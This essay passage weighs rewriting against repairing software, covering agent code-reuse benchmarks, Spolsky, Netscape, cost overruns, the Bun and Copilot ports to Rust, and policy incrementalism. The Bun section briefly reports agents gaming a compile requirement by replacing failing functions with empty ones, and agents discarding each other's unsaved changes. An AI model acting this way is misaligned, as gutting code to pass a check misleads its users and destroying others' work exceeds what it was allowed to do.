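Agents sometimes write a new function that does the same job as an existing one and leave the old one in place. This is a third pattern, distinct from repair and demolition. The old code keeps its faults, and a developer who later fixes a bug in one version has to know that the other exists. In this respect, a parallel version can be worse than a replacement, which removes the old code.

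*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures reuse with a benchmark of 75 chains of five tasks, set in five established Python libraries. Each task asks for three new functions, and the reference solution calls existing functions, some from the library and some from earlier tasks in the chain. The agent starts each task in a fresh session but finds its earlier code in the project, along with a list of the functions it wrote and encouragement to reuse them. The main score is the share of the functions called by the reference solution that the agent's code also calls.

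Ma and colleagues tested four models in two harnesses. The best combination of model and harness failed to call 24 percent of the library functions and 14 percent of the functions it had written earlier. The worst failed to call about half of the library functions and a third of its own. Every combination opened at least 98.9 percent of its relevant earlier functions but called only 67 to 86 percent of them, so the agents were finding their own code without always reusing it. Reuse of their own functions fell from 84 percent in the second task to 69 percent in the fifth.

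Ma and colleagues count a function as duplicated if the agent's new code doesn't call it but does call at least 80 percent of the functions it relies on. After the first task 13.8 percent of the chains contained a duplicate, and after the fifth 50.8 percent did. The share of tests passed hardly changed, so the tests don't reveal the copies. The copies pile up, but the figures are consistent with agents duplicating code at a steady rate, because a chain that has one duplicate stays in the count for good. If 13.8 percent of the clean chains had picked up a duplicate at every step, the total after five tasks would have been 1 − 0.862⁵, or about 52 percent.

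The benchmark has no human baseline, and programmers duplicate code too. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people, but in only one project, crewAI, with 617 pull requests. The researchers used a language model trained on code to score how similar each new function was to the existing functions, and kept the highest score in each pull request. These scores averaged 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. Similar code isn't always redundant, and the researchers checked only ten cases by hand. They also studied reviewers' comments across a wider set of Python projects, and found that comments on agents' pull requests were if anything less negative than those on people's.

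An agent duplicates less code when it is told clearly what already exists. In a further experiment with one model, Qwen3.7-plus, Ma and colleagues varied the task description. The agent reused 30 percent of its own functions when it had no information about earlier work, 68 percent when it had a short list of the functions and a request to reuse them, and 29 percent when it had the full source code but no such request. The request may have contributed as much to the increase as the list did.

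All of these tasks asked for new functions, so they show agents failing to build on old code but don't show whether agents would write a parallel version when they could repair the old one. A parallel version can be the first step of a replacement if someone later moves the rest of the program over to the new code and deletes the old. Ma and colleagues never asked the agents to take that second step.

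## Why programmers came to distrust full rewrites

Programmers argued about rewrites long before AI agents wrote code, and many came to believe that throwing out a working program and starting again is usually a mistake. They have a persuasive explanation of why rewrites fail and some famous examples, but much less evidence on how often rewrites fail or what repairing the same systems would have cost.

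### Spolsky's argument

The programmer Joel Spolsky made the classic case against full rewrites in *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (2000), a post on his blog, Joel on Software. In April 2000, Netscape, whose browser had once dominated the web, was about to release a public test version of its first major update in almost three years. Spolsky blamed the gap on Netscape's decision to rewrite the browser from scratch, which he called the "single worst strategic mistake" a software company can make.

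Spolsky's main premise is that old code contains knowledge recorded nowhere else. He describes a simple function that displays a window but has grown to two pages. Some of its odd-looking lines make it work on computers without Internet Explorer, and others handle low memory or a user removing a floppy disk at the wrong moment. Each of these bugs took weeks of use to find, though the fix may be only a few characters long. Programmers who start again lose the fixes and have to rediscover the bugs. In a follow-up post, *Netscape Goes Bonkers* (2000), Spolsky quotes Lou Montulli, one of the Netscape browser's original programmers, on its code for FTP, an early method of transferring files. Montulli's team had spent three years tuning 5,000 lines to cope with 60 types of server, and a former employee was now rewriting them.

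Spolsky also argues that old code looks worse than it is, because reading code is harder than writing it. He thinks this is why each programmer on a team has their own function for splitting text, a kind of duplication that Ma and colleagues have since measured in agents. If Spolsky is right, a programmer's urge to start over is weak evidence that the program needs a rewrite. He thinks programmers can fix the real problems with smaller changes, such as moving badly placed code bit by bit, rewriting only the slow parts and fixing ugly names with an automated search.

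His last major premise is that a company rewriting its product can sell only the old version and can't add features to it, which gives competitors two or three years to get ahead. Microsoft once tried to rewrite Word and gave up. It lost money, but it still had something to sell because its programmers had kept working on the old version.

These premises show that a rewrite costs more than programmers expect, but not that it always costs more than repair. A fix for a floppy disk bug loses its value once nobody uses floppy disks. Old code can also become dangerous even if nobody changes it, because the software it runs on may stop getting security updates. *Most rewrites serve the engineer, not the business* (Babushka, 2026) accepts that exception but applies Spolsky's main premise to agents, arguing that the expensive part of a rewrite was always rediscovering what the old code already handled,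 not typing the new code. The premise about time matters less to a tax office, which has no competitors, and it would matter less to anyone if agents could finish a rewrite in days.

### Netscape and Firefox

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1997 | Netscape releases version 4 of its browser |
| March 1998 | Netscape publishes most of its source code, which becomes the Mozilla project |
| October 26, 1998 | Mozilla drops the old page-layout and interface code |
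| November 14, 2000 | Netscape 6, the first version built on the new code, comes out |
| June 5, 2002 | Mozilla releases version 1.0 of its own browser suite |
| July 2003 | AOL, which had bought Netscape, cuts the remaining team, and the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation takes over |
| November 2004 | The foundation releases Firefox 1.0 |

Netscape 6 came out only about two years after the company decided to rewrite, and Netscape had already gone 16 months without a major release when it made that decision. Yet Spolsky wrote that the decision set the company back three years.

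Brendan Eich, Mozilla's technical lead, announced the change in his *development roadmap* (1998). He wrote that the features web developers most wanted, such as correct support for the style language CSS, had been hard to build on the old code. The plan was to keep most of the modules behind the interface rather than rewrite everything, but the programmers ended up keeping little besides the JavaScript engine and a library that helped the browser run on different operating systems.

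According to List Apart's *Netscape Bites Bullet*, Netscape first planned to build version 5 on the old code. That version would have come out much sooner but supported web standards little better than version 4. Jamie Zawinski, a founding member of Mozilla who resigned in April 1999 (Festa, 1999), thought the project should have shipped it within six months of publishing the source code. Netscape could have released version 5 while developing the new engine, much as Microsoft kept the old Word going, but nobody knows how many users would have stayed.

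The rewrite also can't have caused the first part of Netscape's decline, which came before the decision to rewrite. The court in the US antitrust case against Microsoft found that Netscape's share of browser use fell from over 70 percent in early 1996 to about 50 percent by late summer 1998 (U.S. Department of Justice, 2006). It also found that Internet Explorer had roughly caught up in quality by late 1996, but that the shift would have been far smaller if Microsoft hadn't used its monopoly power. In February 1998, Microsoft was already using its best model to project that Internet Explorer would have 60 to 68 percent of the market by early 2001. The rewrite probably made things worse, because it left Netscape with little new to offer for two years.

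People usually answer Spolsky by pointing to Firefox, which Mozilla built on Gecko, the layout engine from the rewrite. Firefox still uses Gecko, so the rewrite succeeded as engineering. But Firefox 1.0 came six years after the decision to rewrite, and by then AOL had dismantled Netscape. Mozilla survived partly on donations, including $2 million that AOL pledged over two years (Willison, 2003). The rewrite was worth the wait for people who wanted a good free browser, but Netscape's owners needed customers in 1999 and couldn't wait until 2004.

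### The second system

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, described a different danger in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Engineers designing their first system know how inexperienced they are, so they keep it simple and save their fancier ideas for later. In their second system, they tend to include them all. Brooks called this the second-system effect. One of his examples from OS/360 was a routine that permanently occupied 26 bytes of scarce memory to get the date right on December 31 of leap years, which an operator could have done by hand.

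Brooks was writing about any second system a designer builds, but a rewrite invites the same excess because the team begins with a list of everything the old program lacked. Netscape 6 looks like an example. According to Spolsky, its programmers rebuilt every button and text box and added interchangeable visual themes. He reports that users then complained that right-clicking in a text box no longer opened a menu. Brooks advised managers to hire lead designers who had already built at least two systems. He drew on experience and didn't measure how often the effect occurs.

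In the same book, Brooks advises teams to "plan to throw one away", since the first attempt at something new rarely works well. Spolsky, in his essay, calls this advice dangerous for large commercial programs. Brooks meant a trial version that the team discards before customers depend on it, so the two disagree less than it seems. In the 1995 edition, Brooks withdrew the advice as too simple and recommended growing a program in small steps instead.

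### Replacing a program one function at a time

The main alternative to a full rewrite is to replace the old program gradually while it keeps running. Martin Fowler, who writes about software design, named this method after the strangler figs he saw in Queensland in 2001, vines that grow around a host tree until they can stand on their own. Both Fowler's *Strangler Fig* (2024) and Microsoft (2025) describe the method. Suppose a shop wants to replace a program that handles billing, refunds and payment reminders:

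1. The programmers look for a seam, a place where they can separate one function from the rest. They choose refunds.
2. They put a small program called a façade in front of the old one. Every request now goes to the façade, which at first passes everything on to the old program.
3. They write new code for refunds and set the façade to send refund requests there. Billing and reminders still go to the old program. If the new code fails, the programmers can switch refunds back.
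4. They move the refund data. Microsoft's *strangler fig* guide has them copy the old records to a new database and then record every change in both databases. The new code keeps reading from the old database until the programmers have confirmed that the two match. Then the new database takes over.
5. They do the same for billing and reminders. Once the façade no longer sends anything to the old program, they switch that program off and remove the façade.

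Fowler's method still replaces the old system rather than repairing it, but it deals with much of what worried Spolsky. The shop can keep adding features during the work, and if the programmers forget an old bug fix, the problem appears in one function while the old code is still there to consult. Fowler is less concerned than Spolsky with preserving what the old code does, since he thinks much of its behavior is no longer wanted and copying all of it would be a waste.

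The method also has drawbacks. Old programs rarely divide cleanly into parts that can be replaced separately, so programmers may have to do a lot of work before they can replace anything. They also have to write temporary code to keep the old and new systems working together, which Fowler considers worthwhile because the method lowers the risk. Some projects already work similarly. Landley (2007), in a reply to Spolsky, says that Linux kernel developers tend to evolve old code into new code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub's engineers also went one component at a time, over 135 releases, when they used AI to move the software behind their Copilot agent to another language.

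Gradual replacement can also stall halfway. *Patterns of Legacy Displacement* (Cartwright, Horn and Lewis, 2024) describes a fairly typical client that ran one modernization program after another, each lasting three to five years. Each time, business needs changed partway through and the client started over. It abandoned most of the work from programs planned as a single big switch, while the step-by-step programs only added a layer of newer technology on top of the old. It never switched off any of the old system. The result resembles the parallel functions that agents leave behind, on a much larger scale.

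Cartwright and colleagues are consultants who sell gradual modernization, so their account of gradual programs that failed is stronger evidence than their success story. In that story, a team replaced the software connecting a company's internal systems to a storefront that sold tens of millions of pounds' worth of goods a day.

Few figures compare the two approaches. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) lists an older study of 42 software projects. Projects that used flexible methods took 9 percent more effort than planned on average, compared with 29 percent for projects that completed fixed stages in order. The average delays were 10 and 15 percent respectively, but the median delay was 6 percent in both groups. This is weak support for working in small steps, because managers may have used flexible methods on easier projects and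 the study compared ways of developing software in general rather than ways of replacing an old system.

### The distribution of cost overruns

Flyvbjerg and colleagues' own study is much larger, covering 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014, about half from US government agencies and half from firms. They could calculate the ratio of actual to estimated cost for 4,677 of these projects. The median ratio was 1.0, so the typical project came in on budget. The mean was 1.8, because a minority of projects went far over. Of the 4,677 projects, 495, or about 11 percent, cost more than double the estimate.

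The costs of these 495 projects roughly follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the share that cost more than x times the estimate is about:

share = (x / 2)^−1.3

For x = 4 the share is 41 percent, and for x = 10 it is 12 percent. The formula slightly understates the number of projects beyond 10. It also implies that the average project in this group costs about 8.7 times its estimate, which raises the mean for the whole sample from about 1 to 1.8. So a manager who has seen several rewrites finish on budget may still underestimate how badly the next one could go.

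Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that the extreme cases occur because trouble in one part of a system spreads to the parts that depend on it. They simulated projects with 300 components, let one random component overrun, and passed the overrun on to every component that depended on it. The simulated overruns also followed a power law, but only above about 29 times the budget, compared with twice the budget in the real data. Dependencies could therefore produce this kind of pattern, but the simulation doesn't establish that they caused the overruns in real projects.

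If dependencies cause the overruns, that would be a reason to replace one separable part at a time. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues found similar overruns, relative to budget, in small, medium and large projects. The worst ratio in their sample came from a minor customization job that had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000. Splitting up a replacement still helps because the same proportional overrun adds less money to a smaller budget, provided that trouble in one part doesn't spread to the rest.

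The study covers all kinds of IT projects, so it can't show whether replacements are riskier than other work. The closest category may be enterprise resource planning, large packages that handle accounts, stock and orders, often in place of older programs. These projects had an average ratio of 1.3, the lowest of any type listed. That is slight evidence against the idea that replacements are unusually prone to overruns, although the category may also include upgrades and first installations. Outcomes are probably worse overall than in the sample, because only 29 of the 367 firms that the researchers contacted supplied data, and the data leave out canceled projects.

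### The FBI's Virtual Case File

One project of the kind missing from that sample is the Virtual Case File, which the FBI never finished. In 2001 the FBI tracked its investigations with the Automated Case Support system (ACS), which was obsolete but worked, and planned to let agents use it through a web browser. *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project*, a 2005 audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, reports that after the September 11 attacks the FBI decided web access to ACS wouldn't meet its new needs. It chose to build an entirely new system, on a faster schedule, that would replace paper files and change how agents worked.

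The contractor delivered a first version in December 2003, and the FBI rejected it because it didn't work properly. By the end of 2004, the expected cost had risen from $119.2 million to $170 million. The FBI had only a prototype that let staff approve documents electronically and load them into ACS. It scrapped the project and $105 million worth of unusable code in April 2005, according to *Who Killed the Virtual Case File?* (2005).

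The auditors blamed vague, shifting requirements and weak management, which can ruin any large project. But they also found a problem with the decision to replace the FBI's five main investigative programs. A project manager told them that the initial plan to do so was based on an assumption by the bureau's IT managers, who had not objectively evaluated what the FBI needed.

Famous failures like this one can't show how often rewrites fail because, as with the Cost Explorer outage, the uneventful cases rarely make the news.

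Even a complete list of rewrites would be hard to interpret, because managers tend to rewrite systems that are already in trouble. If those systems later did worse than repaired systems, the rewrite might not be the cause, just as a higher death rate among surgery patients doesn't prove that surgery is harmful. A fair comparison requires an estimate of what repairing the same system would have cost and achieved.

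The Virtual Case File comes closer to this than most cases, because the FBI considered a smaller change, adding web access to ACS, and turned it down. Accounts differ on why. The 2005 audit describes web access as inadequate, whereas Washington Technology's *Justice IG report faults FBI IT management* (2002) reports that the FBI dropped the idea because it would have cost too much. The saving from the smaller change is unknown, because the original $119.2 million was for all of the investigative programs and the audit's summary gives no separate price for web access. The auditors did not recommend going back to it. They advised the FBI to replace ACS as quickly and cheaply as it could, and the FBI planned to build the next system in separate modules. The Virtual Case File's eventual successor, Sentinel, went into use across the bureau in July 2012.

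## The argument that AI agents make rewrites worth doing

The case against rewrites depends on how much work they take, and agents have greatly reduced a large part of that work. People who favor rewriting with agents generally accept that rewrites used to be a bad idea, but they argue that Spolsky's advice suited a time when programmers had to read and write all the code themselves. Engineer's Codex adds that many good engineering habits developed because software took so much work to write, and that teams should now reconsider them.

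### Patch or redesign

*Every bug report is now a patch-or-redesign decision*, an essay updated in July 2026, applies this argument to everyday bugs. Its writer develops Synthesis Console, an open-source tool that displays project notes as web pages. The developer argues that engineers got used to making the smallest possible patch because understanding a program took so long. An engineer might spend a day reading a subsystem and a few minutes typing the fix, so it made sense to read and change as little as possible. An agent can read the whole subsystem, including its tests and change history, in minutes. The developer therefore advises engineers to have an agent read everything, ask what in the design allowed the bug, and only then choose between a patch and a redesign.

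One day's work on Synthesis Console included both a small fix and a redesign. In the morning, the browser was showing old copies of pages. The design was sound, so the developer just added an instruction telling browsers not to store them. Later, some message drafts were missing from a screen. The program looked for drafts under one heading, but the language model that wrote the notes put them wherever they fitted. The developer made the program collect drafts from anywhere in the file, rather than just adding another heading to its list, and then redesigned the code that recognizes headings so that it tolerated variations. The share of headings it could classify rose from about 85 percent to 94.4 percent.

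These redesigns seem reasonable, but the conditions were unusually easy. The developer owned the code, reported the bugs and was able to release 13 versions in a day. Two of those versions fixed regressions (features that had stopped working) in a new screen layout. The essay recommends a plain patch when another team owns the code, when reviewers are short of time, when nobody has run into a real problem, or when the engineer can't test the redesign properly. The developer expects to fix most bugs with a patch. The essay therefore claims only that agents make it easier to find out whether a redesign is needed, not that redesign is usually right.

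The advice is weaker if the agent that reads the code also frames the choice. Asking an agent what is wrong with the design could encourage it to read too much into a small bug, as Zhu, Lim and Kan suspect models already do. An engineer who hasn't read the subsystem will struggle to notice the mistake.

### Bun: 535,000 lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code outside a browser, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust. In Zig, programmers have to release memory themselves when a program no longer needs it. Bun's team kept finding crashes and leaks where the code released memory twice, too early or never. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that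 was then unreleased, did much of the work. Sumner had an interest in the rewrite looking good because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

Sumner made the decision himself. His team had planned to repair the Zig code by adding Rust-style memory handling and enforcing its use in code review. He estimates that a rewrite by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no bug fixes or new features in the meantime, and says they would never have done it. He decided to spend a week testing whether the model could do the rewrite, though he didn't expect it to work. After a few days a large share of the tests passed, and he committed to the rewrite.

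The plan was to translate the code file by file and change its behavior as little as possible:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory.
2. He tried the method on three files. One agent translated each file, two others looked for differences from the original, and another applied the corrections.
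3. Up to 64 agents at a time did the same for all 1,448 files. At this point none of the new code worked.
4. Agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then crashes, then failing tests.
5. Sumner merged the new code once the whole test suite passed on every platform.

Within two minutes of starting on the full set of files, the agents were disrupting each other by running commands that set aside or threw away unsaved changes. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, agents replaced some of the failing functions with empty ones. He responded by changing the instructions rather than correcting the code by hand.

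The main check on the rewrite was Bun's test suite, which was written in TypeScript and so could run on both versions. On one version of Linux, it has about 60,000 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner reports that the team didn't skip or delete any existing tests. In a comment on Hacker News, he added that the merge included five new, inactive tests marking known, unfixed bugs in the port. He also read a lot of the new code next to the old.

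The port introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. For example, one line both updated a list of files and checked the result. Zig always ran that line, but Rust skipped it in the builds that users receive. As a result, a feature that reloads pages during development sometimes broke for users but not for Bun's developers. In another case, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the original value was 2,048. That cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some projects hit the limit.

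The benefits are also substantial. Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. When he built the same project 2,000 times in a row, the Zig version ended up using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the Rust version 609. Some of that difference is due to other work, since the team also improved its tool for detecting leaks. But the team had tried to fix this leak in Zig before and hadn't merged the fix, partly because Zig has no automatic cleanup.

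The 11 days cover only the time up to the merge on May 14, 2026. Sumner writes that he was not yet confident enough to release the code then. On July 19, more than nine weeks after the merge, Willison found the Rust version running inside Claude Code, but it had still not come out as a regular Bun release.

Sumner's method avoided much of what Spolsky warned about. A line-by-line translation keeps the old bug fixes, even if nobody remembers what they are for. It also keeps old mistakes, including an off-by-one error from the Zig code. Bun is good evidence for fast translation backed by strong tests, but it provides little evidence about riskier redesigns like Netscape's.

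### GitHub's Copilot runtime

*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes an even larger port. Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, led the migration of the harness behind GitHub's coding agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. It took about 14.5 weeks.

People chose this rewrite too. According to Engineer's Codex, the team wanted the harness to load directly into software written in any of six languages, instead of running as a separate program. The TypeScript version needed Node.js, a large program that runs JavaScript, and patching the TypeScript code would not have removed that need.

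InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) lists automated tests and human review as checks on this gradual port, which took 128 pull requests. The pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines of new code each, so the reviewers must have been selective. Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no human read all 800,000 lines.

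Toub says the port took about $120,000 in AI usage and three weeks of his time, and estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. These figures seem to leave out the work of his teammates, who reviewed the code and built the parts that connect it to other languages. GitHub claims that "just one engineer" and some agents did the port, which Jovanović considers true only in a narrow sense.

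In GitHub's own benchmarks, the Rust version is 3 to 6 times faster than the old one when it runs as a separate program, and 6 to 21 times faster when another program loads it directly. But in early October, users still had to turn on direct loading, the main reason for the rewrite. It is too early to judge how well the port has held up.

In other rewrites, too, people made the decisions and agents did the work. Willison (2026) quotes a developer of the Ladybird browser who used agents to port part of its JavaScript engine, about 25,000 lines, in two weeks. The developer decided what to port and in what order, and required the new code's output to match the old code's byte for byte. These cases show that agents can do a rewrite quickly, but they don't show whether agents would choose to do one.

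Published accounts of AI-assisted rewrites don't give a success rate. Anthropic's *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* reports that individual developers at the company migrated ten code packages in a month. Anthropic and GitHub both sell coding agents, and companies have little reason to write about rewrites they abandoned. The famous cases were failures in Spolsky's day and are mostly successes now, but neither set is a fair sample.

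### When a rewrite pays for itself

A manager deciding between repair and replacement can compare the costs directly. Replacing a system is cheaper than continuing to repair it if:

writing cost + parallel running + rediscovering lost behavior < upkeep saved per year × years of use

Parallel running is the cost of keeping both systems going until the new one proves reliable. Spolsky worried most about the cost of rediscovering lost behavior. Upkeep includes repairs.

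Suppose a company spends $60,000 a year maintaining its billing program. A new one would cost $20,000 a year to maintain, saving $40,000 a year. The company expects to use the new program for five years. The table gives the costs in thousands of dollars.

| | Cost of replacing | Upkeep saved over five years | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers write the new code | 120 + 30 + 60 = 210 | 5 × 40 = 200 | Repair |
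| Agents write the new code | 12 + 30 + 60 = 102 | 5 × 40 = 200 | Replacement |
| Agents write the new code and halve upkeep on both programs | 12 + 30 + 60 = 102 | 5 × 20 = 100 | Repair, narrowly |

In the second row, replacement is clearly better because agents make the new program cheaper to write. But if agents also halve the upkeep of both programs, to $30,000 a year for the old one and $10,000 for the new one, switching saves only $20,000 a year. The rewrite then takes 5.1 years to pay for itself, almost as long as the 5.25 years it would have taken without agents.

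The last result is close enough that a small change would reverse it. If agents also halved the cost of rediscovering lost behavior, replacing the program would cost 72 and would again be the cheaper option. Once agents write the code, parallel running and lost behavior account for 90 of the 102 that replacement still costs, so they affect the decision far more than the price of new code does.

The actual savings on writing code may be smaller than in this example. Bun's rewrite cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, compares that with a year's base salary for an engineer at a mid-tier US company. If the alternative was three engineers for a year, the agents cut the writing cost by about two thirds, leaving aside Sumner's time and the other costs of employing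 engineers.

The time saved was much greater, and that may be the better argument for using agents. Orosz explains that rewrites usually overrun because the old program keeps changing. A team plans for nine months, but by then the old program has new features to copy, and it gains more while the team copies those. With luck and a two-month ban on new features, the team finishes in 18 months. An 11-day rewrite leaves the old program little time to change. The formula leaves out this advantage unless the manager also counts the value of features that a slow rewrite would delay.

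The formula also leaves out gains in speed, which may make a rewrite worthwhile even if upkeep stays the same, as in GitHub's case. It ignores the years between the costs and the savings, and the small share of IT projects that overrun enormously, both of which weaken the case for a rewrite. Because of those overruns, a manager should enter the average cost over all possible outcomes, which can be well above the most likely cost.

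Keeping an old system can also take a lot of work. Shopify's phone apps used an old version of React Native, a toolkit for building iPhone and Android apps from the same code. Engineer's Codex describes upgrading to the latest version as a small rewrite. Shopify chose a full rewrite instead, with separate code for iPhone and Android. It will have to maintain two codebases instead of one, so its decision makes more sense if agents reduce the work of maintaining them.

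### What agents can't read in the code

Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents especially well because the old program serves as a specification. Anyone can give both versions the same input and compare the results. Turner's *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that automates this comparison, generates unusual cases, and plants bugs to see whether the tests catch them. It then rates the match as proven, partly proven or not proven. But the comparison can only cover inputs that a person or agent thought to include.

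That is a serious limit for a program with many users. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) is about the service that receives requests to Claude from customers' programs. Claude wrote a first version of the new core in about a week, but it was hard to trust because customers often rely on quirks that no test covers. Anthropic checked the new service against the existing one, and teams of agents tracked down and fixed the differences. Anthropic says that with live systems, generating the work is easier than verifying it. In the formula, that verification falls under the cost of parallel running.

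Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, argues that an old system's code no longer fully describes how it behaves, because other teams depend on it in ways that nobody wrote down. An agent can read the whole subsystem in minutes and still miss these dependencies. Osmani recommends sorting code by how dangerous it is to change, and advises against unsupervised rewrites of areas such as billing, payroll and permissions. He wants a person to do the sorting because he finds that an agent left to choose starts with "the scariest file". This is one engineer's impression rather than a measurement, but unlike the Bun and GitHub cases, it concerns what agents choose.

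Reviewing the changes also still takes a lot of work. *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (Mitic and Kelly-Fenton, 2026) describes an agent that makes changes across thousands of Spotify's code repositories, and how its pull requests became a bottleneck. Orosz thinks a project like Bun's needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. Many old programs that people want to replace have neither such an engineer nor such tests.

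Somebody also has to maintain the new code. Sumner had the agents keep the Rust version close to the Zig version partly so his team would still understand it. When outsiders rewrite scientists' programs, the scientists may not understand the new version. Turner reports that Heng Li, who develops widely used genetics software, welcomes rewrites of his tools but acknowledges that such rewrites make maintainers uncomfortable. Turner wonders how he would feel about a huge proposed change in a language he doesn't know.

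### Agents make repair cheaper too

Companies also use agents to maintain the systems they already have. A common job is removing stale feature flags, which are forgotten switches that developers put in code to turn a feature on or off. According to DoorDash, the food delivery company, earlier research found that about a quarter of the flags in open-source projects stay in the code for more than eight years. Each stale flag leaves engineers another code path to understand, and someone may turn it on by accident.

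InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026) reports that Uber's AutoClean system has removed more than 16,000 stale flags and over a million lines of code. The system combines agents with a tool that restructures code by fixed rules. A separate step validates each change, and the team that owns the code then reviews it. This is refactoring rather than a rewrite, but it reduces the clutter that makes engineers want to start again, and it shows that agents can remove code on a large scale when that is their task.

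In a DoorDash evaluation of similar work, AI agents produced usable pull requests for 45 of 50 feature flags, at an average of $4.79 and 13.8 minutes per cleanup, according to InfoQ's *DoorDash Uses Multi Agent LLMs to Clean up 60,000 Feature Flags* (2026). At that price, the $120,000 that GitHub spent on AI usage would pay for about 25,000 cleanups, not counting the engineers' time. Removing flags can't do what GitHub's rewrite did, but a manager with a cluttered program could reasonably try cleanup first.

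Even Bun's team now uses agents for routine repair. Since the merge, an automated system has continuously fed unusual inputs to Bun's parsers, which read code and data files. It passes any bug it finds to Claude, which submits a fix for people to review. Little of this process depends on Rust. Sumner compares the rewrite with fixing memory bugs one at a time forever, but agents would have made those fixes cheaper too. The rewrite may still have been the better choice, since Rust's compiler prevents some of these bugs from coming back and individual fixes don't. Nobody knows how much $165,000 of repairs by agents would have improved the old Zig code.

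## Small steps or a comprehensive plan: the dispute in public administration

Bun's engineers could run the old and new versions of their program against the same tests, but an official who wants to replace a benefit or reorganize an agency has no test suite and can rarely run the old law beside the new one. Scholars of public administration have argued since the 1950s about how officials should proceed without such checks. Some defend incrementalism, which means making small changes to existing policy and correcting them as results come in. Others defend comprehensive planning, in which officials set goals, compare all the main options, and then carry out one overall design.

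### Lindblom's root and branch

Charles Lindblom, an economist and political scientist at Yale, wrote the best-known defense of small steps in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). An official using what he calls the "branch" method, or successive limited comparisons, builds on the present policy in small steps, rather than starting from fundamentals every time as in the "root" method.

The root method was the textbook ideal. *Ends and Means in Planning*, by the political scientist Edward Banfield, describes a rational planner as someone who lists every possible course of action, identifies all the consequences of each, and picks the course with the best consequences. In Lindblom's example, an official sets policy on inflation. Under the root method, the official would rank every value at stake, including full employment, business profits and people's savings. The official would then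 compare all possible policies, from abolishing markets to abolishing public controls, and use economic theory to predict how far each one served those values. Under the branch method, the official would aim for stable prices, consider one or two other goals such as employment, and compare a few familiar policies. The official would pick one and expect to repeat the process when the results fell short.

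| | Root method | Branch method |
|---|---|---|
| When officials settle their goals | Before they look at policies | While they choose between policies |
| Test of a good policy | It is the best means to the agreed goals | Analysts agree on it, whatever their reasons |
| Scope of the analysis | Every important factor | A few options and consequences |
| Main source of knowledge | Theory | Experience with similar policies |

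Lindblom admits that the branch method leaves out important outcomes, options and values, but argues that officials can't avoid leaving things out. A plan with only 20 yes-or-no choices has more than a million possible versions (2²⁰). Lindblom later pointed out, in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (1961), that the US federal budget ran to 2,000 pages, plus many thousands of pages of committee hearings, and doubted that anyone could make all the comparisons a full review required. Dividing the work among committees helps, but somebody still has to coordinate them. Officials who try to consider everything will therefore omit things by accident, whereas the branch method lets them choose what to omit. Small changes also make better use of what officials know, because officials have already seen how similar policies worked.

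Lindblom also thinks people find out what they value by choosing. In the 1961 paper, he describes a car buyer who weighs speed, status and good looks while comparing actual cars, and who thinks of some of these values only then. Similarly, few people can say in the abstract how much inflation they would accept for a given fall in unemployment, but they can choose between two budgets. Choosing between specific policies also lets people agree when a debate about goals would divide them. In the 1959 essay's example, liberals support wider old-age insurance because they want a stronger welfare state, and conservatives support it because they want unions to ask employers for fewer private pensions.

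The rest of Lindblom's argument is that other people correct what a policymaker overlooks. Lindblom writes that almost every interest in the United States has its "watchdog", a group or agency that will object when somebody else's policy harms it. The 1961 paper gives the example of a president who proposes a large highway program for the sake of defense, traffic and economic growth, and ignores everything else. Toll-road authorities and the states object before or during the debate in Congress. Years later, churches notice that people go driving on Sundays instead of attending services, and look for ways to win them back. Lindblom argues that no one had to consider every value, because someone eventually spoke up for each.

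That only works if the neglected group can object effectively while the damage is still reversible. Lindblom concedes that some watchdogs are too weak and that one agency may destroy something before another can protect it. The highway example shows the second problem, because the highways are permanent by the time the churches react.

Lindblom relied mostly on observation, and in 1961 he was still asking for research to document how officials made budget decisions. Later work supports part of his case. *Incrementalism* (Bendor, 2015) finds that the evidence for people's limited ability to analyze policy, and for the effect of conflicting preferences, has grown stronger since 1959. But limited knowledge doesn't by itself make officials cautious. *Assessing incrementalism* (2011) points out that officials who know little may still take a large gamble if they want to look decisive, blame a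 whole system for their problem, and face few institutions that can stop them.

### Popper's piecemeal engineering

The philosopher Karl Popper had already defended small reforms on different grounds in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted "Utopian" engineers, who want to rebuild society to fit an ideal, with "piecemeal" engineers, who look for the worst existing evils and work on them one institution at a time.

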